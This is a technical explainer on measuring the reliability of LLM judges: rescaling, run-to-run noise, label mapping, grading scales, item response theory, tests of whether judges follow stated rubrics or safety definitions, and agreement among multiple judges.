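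Some compression is desirable. The rescaled scores with the smallest squared error have a standard deviation of $r \times s_H$, so if a judge correlates weakly with people, its scores should vary less than theirs. Narayanan's judge had a correlation of 0.57 with the experts on coherence, so its best rescaled scores would have only 57% of the experts' standard deviation. A prompt that pushed it to use the whole scale could make it less accurate. The eight-text judge's scores vary less than they should, with a standard deviation of 0.71 where 1.06 would be best.

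Rescaling can't fix ranking error, because it can't separate two texts that have the same score, or reverse two that are in the wrong order without reversing others. The judge may be applying the wrong criteria or lack information about the text. If both sets of scores have a standard deviation of 1, the ranking term is $2(1-r)$, which is 0.86 for Narayanan's judge on coherence. Some of this error comes from the human panel. Even a judge that matched the experts' consensus perfectly would have a ranking term of 0.22, because its correlation with the panel's scores could not exceed 0.89.

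### Run-to-run noise

An LLM usually chooses its score partly at random, following the probabilities it assigns to the digits, so the same prompt can produce a 4 on one run and a 5 on the next. A setting called temperature controls the amount of randomness. To measure this noise, an evaluator can score every text several times with the same prompt, calculate the variance of each text's scores, and average these variances. Using the mean of $m$ runs as the judge's score divides the noise variance by $m$.

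In a single run, this noise looks like ranking error, and it also hides compression. Suppose the eight-text judge has a noise variance of 0.10, which is about what would happen if it strayed by one point in one run out of nine. Averaging many runs would be expected to change the split to

$$1.40 = 1.00 + 0.35 + 0.05$$

When the judge scores each text several times and random variation is separated out, the estimated ranking error almost disappears. The estimated compression grows, because the random variation had made the judge's scores look more spread out than they were. An evaluator who had the judge score each text only once might have mistaken this variation for ranking error and rewritten the criteria, even though the judge ranks texts very well.

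When a model exposes the probability of each score digit and writes its score without reasoning first, the probability-weighted average score equals the average over infinitely many runs. If the model reasons first, its reasoning also varies between runs, so repeated scoring is still necessary.

### Translating the judge's labels into human ones

In *Aligning Black-box Language Models with Human Judgments*, van den Burg, Suzuki and colleagues (2025) ran the largest test of whether rescaling alone can bring judges closer to people. They used 29 scoring and labelling tasks, nearly all from JUDGE-BENCH, and three models from late 2023 and early 2024: Claude 3 Sonnet, Mixtral 8x7B and Llama 3 70B. The main experiment was zero-shot. For each task and model, they used about 100 texts to learn how the judge's labels correspond to human ones, then tested the result on 300 others. They split tasks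 with fewer than 400 texts in the same proportion. They repeated this with ten random splits and measured accuracy as exact agreement with a human rater.

They describe their method as a linear map. It represents each label as a one-hot vector, a row of zeros with a single 1 in the position of the chosen label. With the judge's vectors stacked in a matrix $Z$ and the human ones in $Y$, the map is

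$$\hat{W} = (Z^\top Z + \lambda I)^{-1} Z^\top Y$$

where $\lambda$ is a tiny constant (0.000001) that prevents division by zero. For a new text, the method looks up the row of $\hat{W}$ for the judge's label and picks the human label with the largest value in it.

The formula is simpler than it looks. Since each row of $Z$ contains a single 1, $Z^\top Z$ is a diagonal matrix that lists how often the judge used each label. Call the count for label $j$ $n_j$. The matrix $Z^\top Y$ counts how often each judge label occurred together with each human label, $n_{jk}$. Each entry of the map is therefore

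$$\hat{W}_{jk} = \frac{n_{jk}}{n_j + \lambda}$$

This is almost exactly the share of texts with judge label $j$ that people labelled $k$. The largest entry therefore corresponds to the most common human label for that judge label, so the method amounts to a lookup table. In the eight-text example, it would change every judge score of 4 to a 3, because people gave those texts 2, 3, 3 and 4.

Despite its name, the map can change scores unevenly. For example, it can turn a 4 into a 2 and leave a 3 alone. If one human label is the most common in every group, the map turns every judge label into that human label, so the judge's labels have no effect on the result.

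Accuracy rose on most tasks, sometimes enormously. These are the percentages before and after mapping on five of them:

| Task | Claude 3 Sonnet | Mixtral 8x7B | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| SummEval fluency | 4.5 → 79.7 | 3.3 → 79.7 | 2.6 → 80.2 |
| Severity of medical queries | 39.7 → 85.0 | 43.2 → 85.3 | 21.1 → 85.2 |
| Type of answer to medical queries | 5.6 → 79.9 | 11.0 → 68.1 | 5.6 → 75.1 |
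| SummEval coherence | 31.5 → 40.2 | 28.8 → 31.6 | 40.9 → 39.9 |
| English–German translation | 19.5 → 26.7 | 17.6 → 25.1 | 17.2 → 23.8 |

In translation, mapping removed much of the judges' leniency, but they still gave many of the scores to the wrong texts. Before mapping, the judges gave mostly high scores on a scale from 0 to 6, while the professional translators used more of the scale. Mapping brought the distribution of the judges' scores much closer to the translators'. Even then, no judge matched an individual translator's score more than 27% of the time, compared with 30% between translators.

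### What the 142% gain consists of

Van den Burg and colleagues report that agreement improved by 142% on average, but this is an average of relative gains, so tasks where agreement started near zero dominate it. Claude's rise on SummEval fluency, from 4.5% to 79.7%, counts as a gain of about 1,670%, while its rise on coherence, from 31.5% to 40.2%, counts as 28%. Without two tasks, fluency and the type of medical answer, the average gain falls to about 29%, and to 14% for Claude. Claude's median gain over all 29 tasks is only 7%.

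Averaged across the three models and all the tasks, accuracy rose from about 47% to 61%. That is a useful improvement from 100 labelled texts and a lookup table, but part of it may not depend on the judges' scores. On SummEval fluency, the three models' accuracies ended within half a point of one another, as they would if the table gave almost every summary the experts' most common score.

The obvious check is to compare the judge's accuracy with a majority-label baseline, the accuracy of giving every text the most common human label. Van den Burg and colleagues don't report this baseline for any task. A judge that always gives the same label can be 80% accurate, but its kappa is 0 and its correlation is undefined because its scores never vary. Reporting kappa or correlation after mapping would have shown how much of the judge's own ranking remained.

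The very low starting point for fluency may also come from the prompt. A widely copied set of SummEval prompts, adapted in OpenAI's *How to evaluate a summarization task*, uses a 1–5 scale for coherence, consistency and relevance but a 1–3 scale for fluency. JUDGE-BENCH took its SummEval data from the project behind those prompts. If its fluency prompt used the same short scale, the judges could score no higher than 3 while the experts could give a 5, and single-digit agreement would be weak evidence of how well the models recognise fluent writing. Agreement this low is a reason to check first whether the judges and the experts used the same scale.

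The medical tasks are more complicated. Van den Burg and colleagues attribute the jump on the type of answer to the nurse who labelled the data often choosing "not medical" where the models chose "non-serious", which the map learned to translate. A lookup table suits this kind of disagreement, in which a judge and a person group the same texts together but name the group differently.

However, the example doesn't fit the task, because "non-serious" is not one of the six labels in its prompt, which range from "non-medical query" to "treatment or diagnosis". It belongs to the other task, which grades the severity of the query. The labels come from Abercrombie and Rieser (2022), *Risk-graded Safety for Handling Medical Queries in Conversational AI*, for which one nurse graded questions from a medical forum and the answers to them. In the samples used to test a classifier, the nurse had graded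 87% of the medical queries "non-serious". Bavaresco and colleagues describe the JUDGE-BENCH version as consisting of medical queries, so answering "non-serious" every time would score about 85% on severity. All three models ended at about that score. If they reached it by answering that way, the map mostly turned other labels into "non-serious", which is the opposite of the nurse example.

The gain looks more genuine for the type of answer. Abercrombie and Rieser collected answers from Amazon's Alexa, a research chatbot and Reddit users, and no single type made up more than about 61% of the answers from any source. Giving every answer the same label therefore couldn't have reached the 68 to 80% that the mapped judges achieved. The judges' labels must have contained information about the nurse's labels, even though Bavaresco and colleagues found kappas close to zero on this dataset. Kappa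 counts only identical labels as agreement, so it can be close to zero even when a judge groups answers correctly but consistently gives the groups the wrong names.

Van den Burg and colleagues also report that mapped judges matched people more often than people matched one another on four of the six tasks with several raters. A program that gives every text the same score can do this too. Suppose raters give the scores 1 to 5 to 10%, 20%, 40%, 20% and 10% of texts, and agree only as often as chance predicts. Two of them will match on 26% of texts, but a program that always answers 3 will match each of them on 40%. Four of the six tasks come from one set of news summaries on which, according to Bavaresco and colleagues, the human raters had a Krippendorff's alpha of only 0.11, where 0 means chance-level agreement.

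The method needs little data when the mismatch is large. With 20 labelled texts instead of 100, mapped accuracy on SummEval fluency was still about 77%. Smaller gains were less reliable with 20 texts, and mapping made Claude worse on eight tasks instead of four. The maps also transferred between similar tasks. A map learned from coherence labels on one set of written reasoning improved all three judges on three other sets. This suggests that some of a judge's scoring habits carry over from task to task, but the same result could occur if the sets had the same most common label.

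Evaluators should try a simple rescaling of the judge's scores before changing the prompt or training the judge. They should compare the rescaled scores with both the raw scores and a baseline that gives every text the same score, on texts not used to fit the rescaling.

### The choice of grading scale

*Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a judge's scores on different scales are equivalent once converted to a common scale. Six models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Mistral 7B, scored 5,497 items from six benchmarks on scales of 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100. Twelve graduate students scored 150 of these items, 25 per benchmark, on the same three scales. The models and students could all give fractional scores, so the scales differed only in their range.

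The measure of agreement was the intraclass correlation. In the form used here, it is the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between texts:

$$\text{ICC} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{text}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{text}} + \sigma^2_{\text{rater}} + \sigma^2_{\text{error}}}$$

A lenient judge increases the rater variance in the denominator of the intraclass correlation, which lowers that correlation but not the Pearson correlation. For the eight texts, the intraclass correlation is 0.53 and the Pearson correlation is 0.87.

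Changing the scale can change a model's scores even after they are converted to a common range. In Li and colleagues' tests, agreement between each model's scores on the three scales averaged 0.96 on moral choices and 0.95 on toxicity, but 0.74 on MT-Bench's open-ended answers, where Mistral 7B's agreement was only 0.48. The models ran at a temperature of 1, so part of this inconsistency is presumably random variation between runs, which repeated runs on a single scale would have isolated.

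Agreement between the average of the six models and the average of the students also depended on the scale:

| Items | 0–5 | 0–10 | 0–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All six benchmarks | 0.853 | 0.805 | 0.840 |
| Sentence similarity | 0.905 | 0.878 | 0.928 |
| SummEval | 0.582 | 0.463 | 0.567 |
| MT-Bench | 0.517 | 0.570 | 0.470 |

Li and colleagues conclude that LLM judges agree most with people on a 0–5 scale, which did best on four of the six benchmarks, but the evidence for a general rule is weak. With 25 items per benchmark, differences of a few hundredths could easily be chance. Gemini's agreement with the students on the 0–100 scale varied between 0.70 and 0.78 when only the temperature changed, a wider range than the overall difference between the best and worst scales. The choice of model mattered more than the choice of scale. On the 0–5 scale, GPT-4o's agreement with the students was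 0.82 and Mistral 7B's was 0.60. Testing two or three scales on one's own data seems wiser than adopting 0–5 by default.

The SummEval result shows why one measure isn't enough. The models' average score differed from the students' by only half a point out of 5, and Li and colleagues describe the correlation as relatively high, but the intraclass correlation was just 0.58. When most summaries are of similar quality, half a point is large compared with the differences between them, and any leniency or compression lowers the intraclass correlation further.

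Combining benchmarks hides this problem. The models' average score had a reliability of 0.94 over all 150 items but only 0.57 on SummEval, where the students' average reached 0.93. The student panel was larger, but this explains only part of the difference. By the Spearman-Brown formula, doubling the panel of models to twelve would raise its reliability on SummEval to about 0.73.

### Information lost in whole-number scores

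A whole-number score also discards what the judge's probabilities reveal about its second choice. If a judge puts 60% on 4 and 40% on 5 for one summary, and 60% on 4 and 40% on 3 for another, its most probable digit is a 4 both times. The probability-weighted averages, 4.4 and 3.6, separate the two. Wang, Song and colleagues (2025), in *TrustJudge*, prove that whole-number scoring can merge different distributions in this way and that the weighted average separates the ones they construct. (It can't separate every pair, since a certain 3 and an even split between 2 and 4 have the same average.)

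One method has the judge score on a finer scale, such as 1 to 100, averages the possible scores, weighted by their probabilities, and converts the result back to the original range. This reduced how often a judge's single-answer scores conflicted with its own pairwise choices, from 23.3% to 14.9% for Llama 3.1 70B and from 28.0% to 22.6% for GPT-4o. The finer scale also reduced conflicts in ordinary whole-number scoring.

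Much of this improvement probably comes from breaking ties. Wang and colleagues count a conflict when two answers have the same score but the judge prefers one in a direct comparison. Such ties are common on a five-point scale and rare with fractional scores. Fractional scores are useful for ranking texts, but the improvement only shows that the judge's scores are more consistent with its own comparisons.

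The effect on accuracy was smaller. Wang and colleagues compared their score and the ordinary one with a reference score that people had reviewed. Theirs was closer between 45% and 57% of the time, depending on the model and the scale, where 50% would mean no difference. Finer scoring therefore recovers distinctions that the judge was already making, but people may not make the same ones.

Averaging also tends to pull scores closer to the middle of the scale than single scores would be. If a judge puts equal probability on 3 and 5, the weighted average is 4, and the average can reach 5 only if the judge puts all its probability on 5. The formula printed in *TrustJudge* would greatly exaggerate this effect if applied literally. It exponentiates the probabilities before normalising them, so on a five-point scale a judge that put all its probability on 5 would end up with 3.5. The accompanying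 text describes first converting the probabilities to logits (roughly, their logarithms), which avoids the problem. Dividing each probability by the total for all valid scores has the same effect and is easier to check.

Wang and colleagues favour a 100-point scale in *TrustJudge*, while Li and colleagues favour 0–5 in their grading-scale study. These results are compatible because *TrustJudge* mainly measures a judge's consistency with itself, and the grading-scale study measures its agreement with people. The judges in Li's study could also give fractional scores such as 3.7, so the short scale did not force them to round.

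### Item response theory

Item response theory comes from educational testing, where it separates a pupil's ability from the difficulty of the questions. Applied to judges, it separates the quality of a text from the standard that the judge sets for each score. Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, use a version for ordered scores called the graded response model. It gives the probability that text $j$ will score at least $k$:

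$$P(Y_j \geq k) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha(\theta_j - \beta_k)}}$$

Here $\theta_j$ is the quality of the text as the judge perceives it, on a scale where an average text is about 0 and most texts lie between −2 and 2. The threshold $\beta_k$ is the quality at which a text has a 50% chance of scoring $k$ or more. The discrimination $\alpha$ controls how sharply that chance rises with quality around the threshold.

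Suppose a judge has $\alpha = 2$ and a threshold of 0 for a score of 4. An average text then has a 50% chance of getting at least a 4, and a text one unit better has an 88% chance. If the threshold dropped to −1, the average text would have an 88% chance. A lenient judge has low thresholds for every score. If the thresholds are far apart relative to the spread in the texts' quality, the scores are compressed because most texts fall between the same two thresholds. A low $\alpha$ means the scores depend only weakly on quality, as they would with a lot of noise.

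These parameters are hard to compare between judges that use different parts of the scale. A judge that never gives a 1 or a 2, like the one in the eight-text example, provides no data for estimating its thresholds for those scores. Choi and colleagues therefore base their comparisons on the quality estimates.

The researchers tested seven judges, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and two Llama 4 models, on text and image tasks. Each judge scored every item with four versions of its prompt: the original, one with typing errors, one with extra line breaks and one with a few words replaced by synonyms. The researchers used a statistical model to estimate a single quality for each item and separate thresholds and discrimination for each prompt version. They then used two statistics to check whether each judge was consistent enough to compare with human raters.

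Prompt consistency starts from the items that received the same score and measures how much their estimated quality varies. It then compares this spread across the four prompts, and the spread should differ by no more than about 10%. Marginal reliability is the share of the variation in estimated quality that is not uncertainty in the estimates:

$$\rho = \frac{\text{variance of the estimated qualities}}{\text{variance of the estimated qualities} + \text{average uncertainty}}$$

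Reliability should be at least 0.7. If a judge has good reliability but poor prompt consistency, it is probably oversensitive to the prompt's wording. Poor reliability suggests that the judge or the scale barely distinguishes the texts.

On SummEval coherence, all seven judges had a reliability of 0.84 or more, but only Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o-mini also met the limit for prompt consistency. For GPT-4o, the spread varied by 29% between prompts. No judge passed both tests on every quality. All of them ran at a temperature of 0, where a model always writes its most probable token, so trivial changes in wording can affect a judge's results even at a low temperature. A thorough measurement of noise should include a few of these changes as well as repeated runs.

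The length of the scale affected reliability. When the judges rated the naturalness of chatbot replies, their reliability was between 0.57 and 0.87 on the original three-point scale and between 0.91 and 0.95 on a five-point scale. Using a seven-point scale did not consistently improve reliability further.

Choi and colleagues compared judges with people by measuring the distance between the distributions of their quality estimates. They treat a large distance as a sign of leniency if the two sets of estimates cover a similar range. That interpretation is doubtful, because their statistical model assumes that quality averages about 0 for every judge, so generosity should appear in the thresholds instead. The distance also ignores which text has which estimate, so a judge that ranked the texts in the reverse of the human order could still have a distance of zero. The difference in mean scores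 is a simpler and more trustworthy measure of leniency.

In their most useful comparison, Choi and colleagues group the items by human score and plot the judge's median quality estimate for each group. On SummEval coherence, the line rose for every judge, though more steeply for some. They call this a calibration mismatch, meaning that judges and people assess the same quality but on different scales. On the visual quality of edited images, the line flattened or fell as human scores rose. They call this a validity gap, because the judges may have been evaluating something different from what people evaluated.

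A rising line is encouraging, but judges and people may still rank texts differently, because medians can rise smoothly across groups even when many individual texts are badly out of place. On the text tasks, the correlations between judges and people were only about 0.2 to 0.5. If they differed only in how they used the scale, the correlations would be much closer to the ceiling set by the human ratings.

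## Testing whether the judge applies the stated criteria

Rescaling the judge's scores doesn't correct its ranking errors. One explanation for these errors is that the judge isn't applying the rubric. During training, a model learns a lot about what people consider good writing, a correct answer or a dangerous request, and it may score by those standards whatever the prompt says. These standards are its prior, meaning how it would judge a text without any instructions.

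A judge can agree closely with people even if it ignores the rubric. Most rubrics reward qualities that models already score highly, such as clear sentences and relevant content, so a judge that ignored the rubric would give much the same scores as one that followed it. Their scores would differ only when the rubric departs from common standards. For example, a bank might want its chatbot to refuse all questions about tax, so its rubric would count even a helpful, accurate answer as a failure.

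Bayes' rule shows how a strong prior could override a clear instruction. Suppose a trained model assigns a 99% probability to a request being unsafe, odds of 99 to 1, and the prompt contains a rule that makes the request safe. If the model treats the rule as evidence that favours "safe" by 9 to 1, the odds of "unsafe" fall only to 11 to 1, and the model still answers "unsafe" with 92% confidence. With a prior of 50%, the same rule would raise the probability of "safe" to 90%. Nobody knows whether LLMs weigh instructions this way, but if they do, instructions should matter most where the prior is weak, which can be tested.

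### Three tests

The easiest test is to remove the criteria and score the same answers again. For the sample coherence prompt, this means deleting the definition of coherence and the descriptions of the scale points, then rescoring the summaries. If agreement with human raters falls, the judge was using the deleted text. If agreement stays the same, the judge may not be using the criteria, or it may already apply the same meaning of coherence without them, in which case nothing needs fixing.

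Changing the criteria can help show whether a judge applies them. The evaluator adds a rule that should change a known set of scores, such as a maximum of 2 for any summary longer than three sentences, and counts how many of those scores change. If the judge keeps its old scores, it isn't following the rule, but this might be because it misinterpreted the rule or can't tell which summaries the rule covers.

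To check whether a word's usual associations keep the judge from following an altered rule, the evaluator keeps the rule but replaces the loaded words with neutral labels, so that "coherence" becomes "property A". If the judge now follows the rule, it was already able to understand the rule, and the original word's associations were interfering. If it still fails, the problem is more likely to be the rule or the judge's ability.

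Each test also needs a second run with the original prompt, because some scores change by chance.

### Removing the criteria

Murugadoss, Poelitz and colleagues (2025) ran the first test in *Evaluating the Evaluator*. They used eight datasets with 34 criteria in total, including the fluency of news summaries, the empathy of short stories and the logic of worked solutions. They gave each judge three prompts. The first, a generic prompt, asked only for a rating of the response's quality from 1 to 5. The second added the name of a criterion, such as "Logicality". The third, the full rubric, also defined the criterion and described every score, using wording from the human raters' guidelines.

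They also scored texts without a prompt, using the model's perplexity. Perplexity measures how poorly the model predicts each successive token, so a text with low perplexity resembles the model's training data. As a quality score, it therefore reflects almost entirely the model's prior.

GPT-4 Turbo's average correlation with human ratings was 0.41 with the generic prompt, 0.47 with the criterion named and 0.47 with the full rubric. Across the six general-purpose models, naming the criterion added about 0.04 and the rest of the rubric about 0.02. The smaller models varied more. The full rubric raised Llama 3 8B's correlation from 0.29 to 0.35 but lowered Phi-3 Medium's from 0.37 to 0.33.

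The average conceals large differences between tasks:

| Dataset | Perplexity | Generic prompt | Criterion named | Full rubric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SummEval (news summaries) | 0.41 | 0.35 | 0.37 | 0.38 |
| TopicalChat (conversations) | 0.19 | 0.42 | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| Hanna (stories) | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.26 | 0.32 |
| TheNextChapter (stories) | 0.28 | 0.19 | 0.27 | 0.34 |
| Roscoe (step-by-step reasoning) | 0.16 | 0.29 | 0.35 | 0.39 |

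On SummEval, the judges ranked summaries almost as well without the criteria as with them, and perplexity did better than any of the prompts. For fluency alone, perplexity had a correlation of 0.43 with human ratings, compared with 0.31 for the full rubric. The rubric helped most on stories and reasoning, where the criteria are less standard. Murugadoss and colleagues sorted the criteria into four groups, and those about how engaging a text is gained the most. This fits the prediction about weak priors, since a model has probably seen far more judgments of grammar than of how surprising a story is.

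Scoring some criteria depends more on the judge's ability than on its instructions. Telling a judge how to score a wrong solution helps little if the judge can't work out the right answer. On the logical correctness of solutions, GPT-4's correlation was 0.68 and Llama 3 70B's was 0.34, and only GPT-4 gave wrong solutions low scores.

Correlation doesn't measure leniency, so these results can't show whether descriptions such as "The story roughly makes sense" for a 3 made the judges stricter or more generous. The change in mean score would have shown this. The small gains in correlation show that detailed rubrics barely improved how the judges ranked the texts, but they don't show that the judges ignored the rubrics.

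Studies of essay scoring, which mostly measure agreement on the scores themselves, have mixed results on whether a more detailed rubric helps. In *Do We Need a Detailed Rubric for Automated Essay Scoring* (2025), a simplified rubric did about as well as a detailed one for three of four models, and the fourth, Gemini 1.5 Flash, did worse with the detailed one. *Automated Multiple Mini Interview (MMI) Scoring* (2026) reports that the detailed rubrics of a well-known essay dataset worked better than a generic one.

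### Changing the criteria

In *Safety Is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026) ran all three tests on 13 judges that label requests to a chatbot as safe or unsafe. The judges included GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and three models fine-tuned for safety classification. They call the second property steerability, the share of verdicts that change when the stated criteria change.

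The researchers' safety definition covers five categories: misinformation, self-harm, sexual content, child sexual exploitation, and violence and hate. A request is unsafe only if its severity is high in at least one category, so a neutral question about eating disorders is safe. The main dataset contains 779 requests in French, Arabic, Korean and Japanese. Human annotators had recorded each request's category and severity separately, so the researchers could work out the correct label under any new definition without collecting more ratings.

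Removing the definition changed average accuracy by no more than 0.02 across all the datasets. This result alone is ambiguous, because the definition resembles the policies that AI companies already train their models to follow.

The researchers then altered the definition in two ways. One version made every mention of self-harm safe and every mention of sexual content unsafe. The other made any mention of the five categories unsafe, so that even asking where to find help with self-harm was unsafe. Over 15% of verdicts on the multilingual requests should have changed, but the judges changed about 5% on average, and their accuracy under the new definitions dropped by as much as 0.15.

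A control experiment suggests that the judges could follow an unfamiliar definition. Alloula and colleagues told them that only mentions of ball sports are unsafe and had them judge texts about sports and school subjects. Most judges were over 95% accurate. Most also followed the definition when given dangerous requests, labelling them safe, but the Claude models and Cohere's Tiny Aya got 15 to 45% of these wrong. Two of the judges fine-tuned for safety also did badly. Rewording the original prompt without changing its meaning had little effect on accuracy, so general sensitivity to wording isn't the explanation either.

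Steerability varied between judges, with GPT-5.2 among the most steerable and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the least. Judges that adapted to one altered definition tended to adapt to the other, with correlations of 0.55 to 0.65. Steerability wasn't significantly correlated with accuracy under the original definition, so the judge that agrees best with people on a standard benchmark won't necessarily follow an unusual policy.

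### Replacing the loaded words

In the third test, the judges sorted the same requests into categories "1" and "2", using rules equivalent to the safety definitions but with no mention of safety. Their accuracy under the original definition was about the same as before. When given the altered definitions, they changed more than twice as many verdicts as before, but still fewer than they should have.

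The improvement from renaming the labels is the best evidence that the prior is responsible. If the judges had misread the requests, they would have done so under either set of labels. If the altered rules had been too complicated, renaming the labels shouldn't have helped so much. The most likely explanation is that a model that has learned to associate certain content with the word "unsafe" has trouble giving that content any other label.

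However, the neutral prompt changed more than the labels. The safety prompt defines low and high severity for each category, and a separate rule makes only high severity unsafe. The neutral prompt lists directly, for each category, which content belongs in 1 and which in 2. This removes a step, so some of the improvement may come from the clearer layout. Putting the words "safe" and "unsafe" back into the new layout would show how much.

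Steerability also counts every changed verdict, right or wrong. Alloula and colleagues report accuracy separately for ten combinations of dataset, task and altered definition. Neutral labels raised accuracy in eight of them, with the largest gain from 57.5% to 68.1%. But when the judges assessed chatbot replies to the multilingual requests under the stricter definition, accuracy fell from 68.4% to 49.4%, about what guessing would achieve. Neutral labels make verdicts easier to change, but an evaluator still has to check that the new verdicts are correct.

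The finding doesn't always hold, even for safety. Alloula and colleagues cite an earlier study of four judges, some of which adapted when a strict definition was replaced with a lenient one. The judges that Alloula and colleagues tested also used new information about unfamiliar slang, but that is a different ability from following a changed policy.

### From safety labels to quality scores

Safety is probably an extreme case. Developers train models specifically to recognise dangerous requests and to resist instructions that would redefine what is dangerous. They have no comparable reason to train a model to keep to one definition of coherence. A model's standards for writing come from less targeted training, so they may be easier to override. The gains from full rubrics on stories suggest that judges do use the stated criteria when they have few firm standards from training.

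In *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) kept the criteria but reversed the scale for quality scores, so that 1 meant excellent and 5 meant poor. They then subtracted each score from 6 to convert it back to the original scale. A judge that ignored the reversal would give the same number as before, so its converted score would match the original only when that number was 3. They also ran the normal prompt twice to allow for random variation.

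On SummEval, GPT-5.4's scores matched after reversal 82% of the time, compared with 86% for two runs of the normal prompt. The figures for GPT-4o-mini were 65% and 90%. Reversal reduced agreement by more than the researchers' threshold of two percentage points in 30 of 35 combinations of judge and benchmark, so the association between high numbers and good texts affects scores. But the effect on GPT-5.4 is small, and a judge that ignored the reversal could reach 82% only by giving most summaries a 3. Current judges seem able to follow an unnatural scale for quality most of the time, but this doesn't show that they would follow unnatural criteria.

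An experiment that changed the criteria themselves gave a much worse result, but it used a weak judge, a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues, 2026) reversed individual criteria in a medical benchmark, which should have flipped every verdict. Only 16.8% flipped for answers written by one model and 32.2% for answers written by another. When the researchers instead kept the criterion and replaced a good answer with a bad one, only 37.7% flipped. A judge that often can't tell whether an answer meets a criterion will also fail to respond when the criterion changes, whether or not it has a strong prior.

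A convincing test of quality judging would give a capable judge altered criteria under both their usual names and neutral ones. Until someone runs that test, the safety results give us reason to suspect, but do not prove, that a quality judge that ignores its rubric is relying on a prior.

### Agreement among judges

If LLM judges score by standards learned in training, and different companies train their models on similar data, the judges should share some standards that people don't. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues, 2026) looked for this pattern in the scores that three people and five LLM judges, including GPT-4, Grok 4 and DeepSeek-R1, gave the same 1,182 answers. The answers were to questions about health, finance and daily life in eight Indian languages.

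The analysis treats each set of scores as an arrow. Subtract the judge's mean from its scores, and the remaining numbers, one per text, give the direction and length of an arrow in a space with as many dimensions as there are texts. Do the same for the human scores. The angle $\theta$ between the two arrows is tied to their Pearson correlation:

$$\cos\theta = r$$

At 0° the judge ranks the texts as people do, with the same relative spacing between scores, and at 90° the two sets of scores are uncorrelated. For the eight texts scored in the first section, the correlation of 0.87 corresponds to an angle of 30°. The angle contains the same information as the correlation, so it is also unaffected by leniency and compression.

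These are the average correlations between individual judges and individual people:

| What they scored | Two judges | Judge and person | Two people | Judge–person as share of two people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task quality | 0.53 | 0.42 | 0.47 | 88% |
| Linguistic acceptability | 0.36 | 0.21 | 0.36 | 58% |
| Hallucinations | 0.35 | 0.24 | 0.36 | 66% |

Task quality measures whether an answer satisfies constraints that a rater can check. Mukherjee and colleagues class the other two criteria as subjective. On those two, judges agree with one another about as much as human raters do, but they agree much less with the human raters. Random errors would lower agreement among judges as well, so the judges must have something in common that the human raters lack.

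The paper gives examples from health advice of what that might be. In one, a Kannada speaker asks how to complain about a local health centre that demands money for treatment. The judges favoured detailed instructions for filing a complaint, while people cared more that the answer recognised the risk of retaliation and the asker's dependence on the centre. The researchers picked these examples by hand and treat them as illustrations only.

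On a second benchmark of health advice, 14 judges had an average correlation of only 0.09 with people. This result is harder to interpret because the data merge the ratings of 15 annotators into one set without identifying them, so nobody can check whether the annotators agreed with one another. A near-zero correlation can be due to the human raters rather than the judges, as with SummEval's crowdworkers.

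### Why adding judges doesn't help enough

As with human raters, averaging several judges cancels only the errors that differ between them. If judges correlate at $r_{JJ}$ with one another and at $r_{JH}$ with the human reference, the average of $k$ judges should have a correlation of roughly

$$r_k = \frac{r_{JH}}{\sqrt{r_{JJ} + (1-r_{JJ})/k}}$$

As $k$ grows, this approaches $r_{JH}/\sqrt{r_{JJ}}$ and stops. The same formula works for people, with their correlations in place of the judges'.

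Mukherjee and colleagues scored both judges and a held-out person against the mean of the other two people. Below are their average angles converted back to correlations, with the limits that the formula gives:

| What they scored | One judge | Five judges | Unlimited judges (formula) | One person | Unlimited people (formula) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task quality | 0.49 | 0.63 | 0.67 | 0.55 | 0.80 |
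| Linguistic acceptability | 0.25 | 0.38 | 0.42 | 0.43 | 0.72 |
| Hallucinations | 0.29 | 0.41 | 0.49 | 0.44 | 0.73 |

On all three, averaging five judges does considerably better than using one, and on task quality two judges are enough to match a person. But on linguistic acceptability, averaging even an unlimited number of similar judges would only about match one person, while adding more people would keep improving the result, up to 0.72.

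Mukherjee and colleagues go further and conclude that no number of these judges would match one person on either subjective criterion. They extrapolate by assuming that each additional judge adds a fixed fraction of the improvement the previous one added. The benefit of averaging shrinks more slowly than that, and the formula predicts that a very large panel would slightly outperform one person on hallucinations. Their main point still holds, because matching one person is a low standard for a panel of unlimited size.

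Clearer instructions, like larger panels, can fail to bring judges closer to human raters. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) found that clarifying rubrics without using any human ratings made judges agree more with one another but no more with people.

Mukherjee and colleagues call their geometric account of the disagreement predictive, not causal. They can't tell whether judges miss what matters to people or detect it but give it too little weight. Noisy labels, ambiguous questions and unfamiliar material could also contribute. The researchers never varied the rubric alone, so the study doesn't identify a root cause in the sense used here. Their comparison of checkable and subjective criteria also includes only one checkable criterion. Calling hallucinations subjective is debatable, since whether an answer contains unsupported claims is at least partly a matter of fact. The judges' weak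 knowledge of Indian languages and local facts might explain some of what looks like a difference in values.

### Ranking competing qualities

*JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examines whether judges miss a quality or give it too little weight. It separates perception, which is how a judge compares two answers on a particular quality, from prioritization, which is how much that quality counts towards the verdict. The study covers 50,013 pairs of answers, 21 judges and 87 qualities, such as clarity, specificity and empathy. Because it uses pairwise comparisons, its numbers don't apply directly to scoring single answers.

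Judges often agreed on the answers' qualities but chose different winners. In one pair of answers about home workouts, 8 judges preferred the first and 11 the second. All 19 found the second answer more specific, and all 18 that gave a consistent verdict on insight found the first more insightful. Across the whole collection, two judges agreed on 85.9% of the individual qualities when they picked different winners, compared with 91.9% when they picked the same one.

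The 85.9% probably overstates how much judges agree about the qualities of answers. Cao and colleagues counted a comparison only if both judges gave a definite answer that stayed the same when the order of the texts was reversed, which leaves out many of the difficult cases. Agreement was also lower on some of the most important qualities. When two judges picked different winners, they agreed 91.5% of the time on which answer was more harmful, but only 66.0% on which had the more correct final answer and 64.2% on which was more factually accurate. Chance agreement would be 50%. Judges may therefore often pick different winners because they disagree about the facts.

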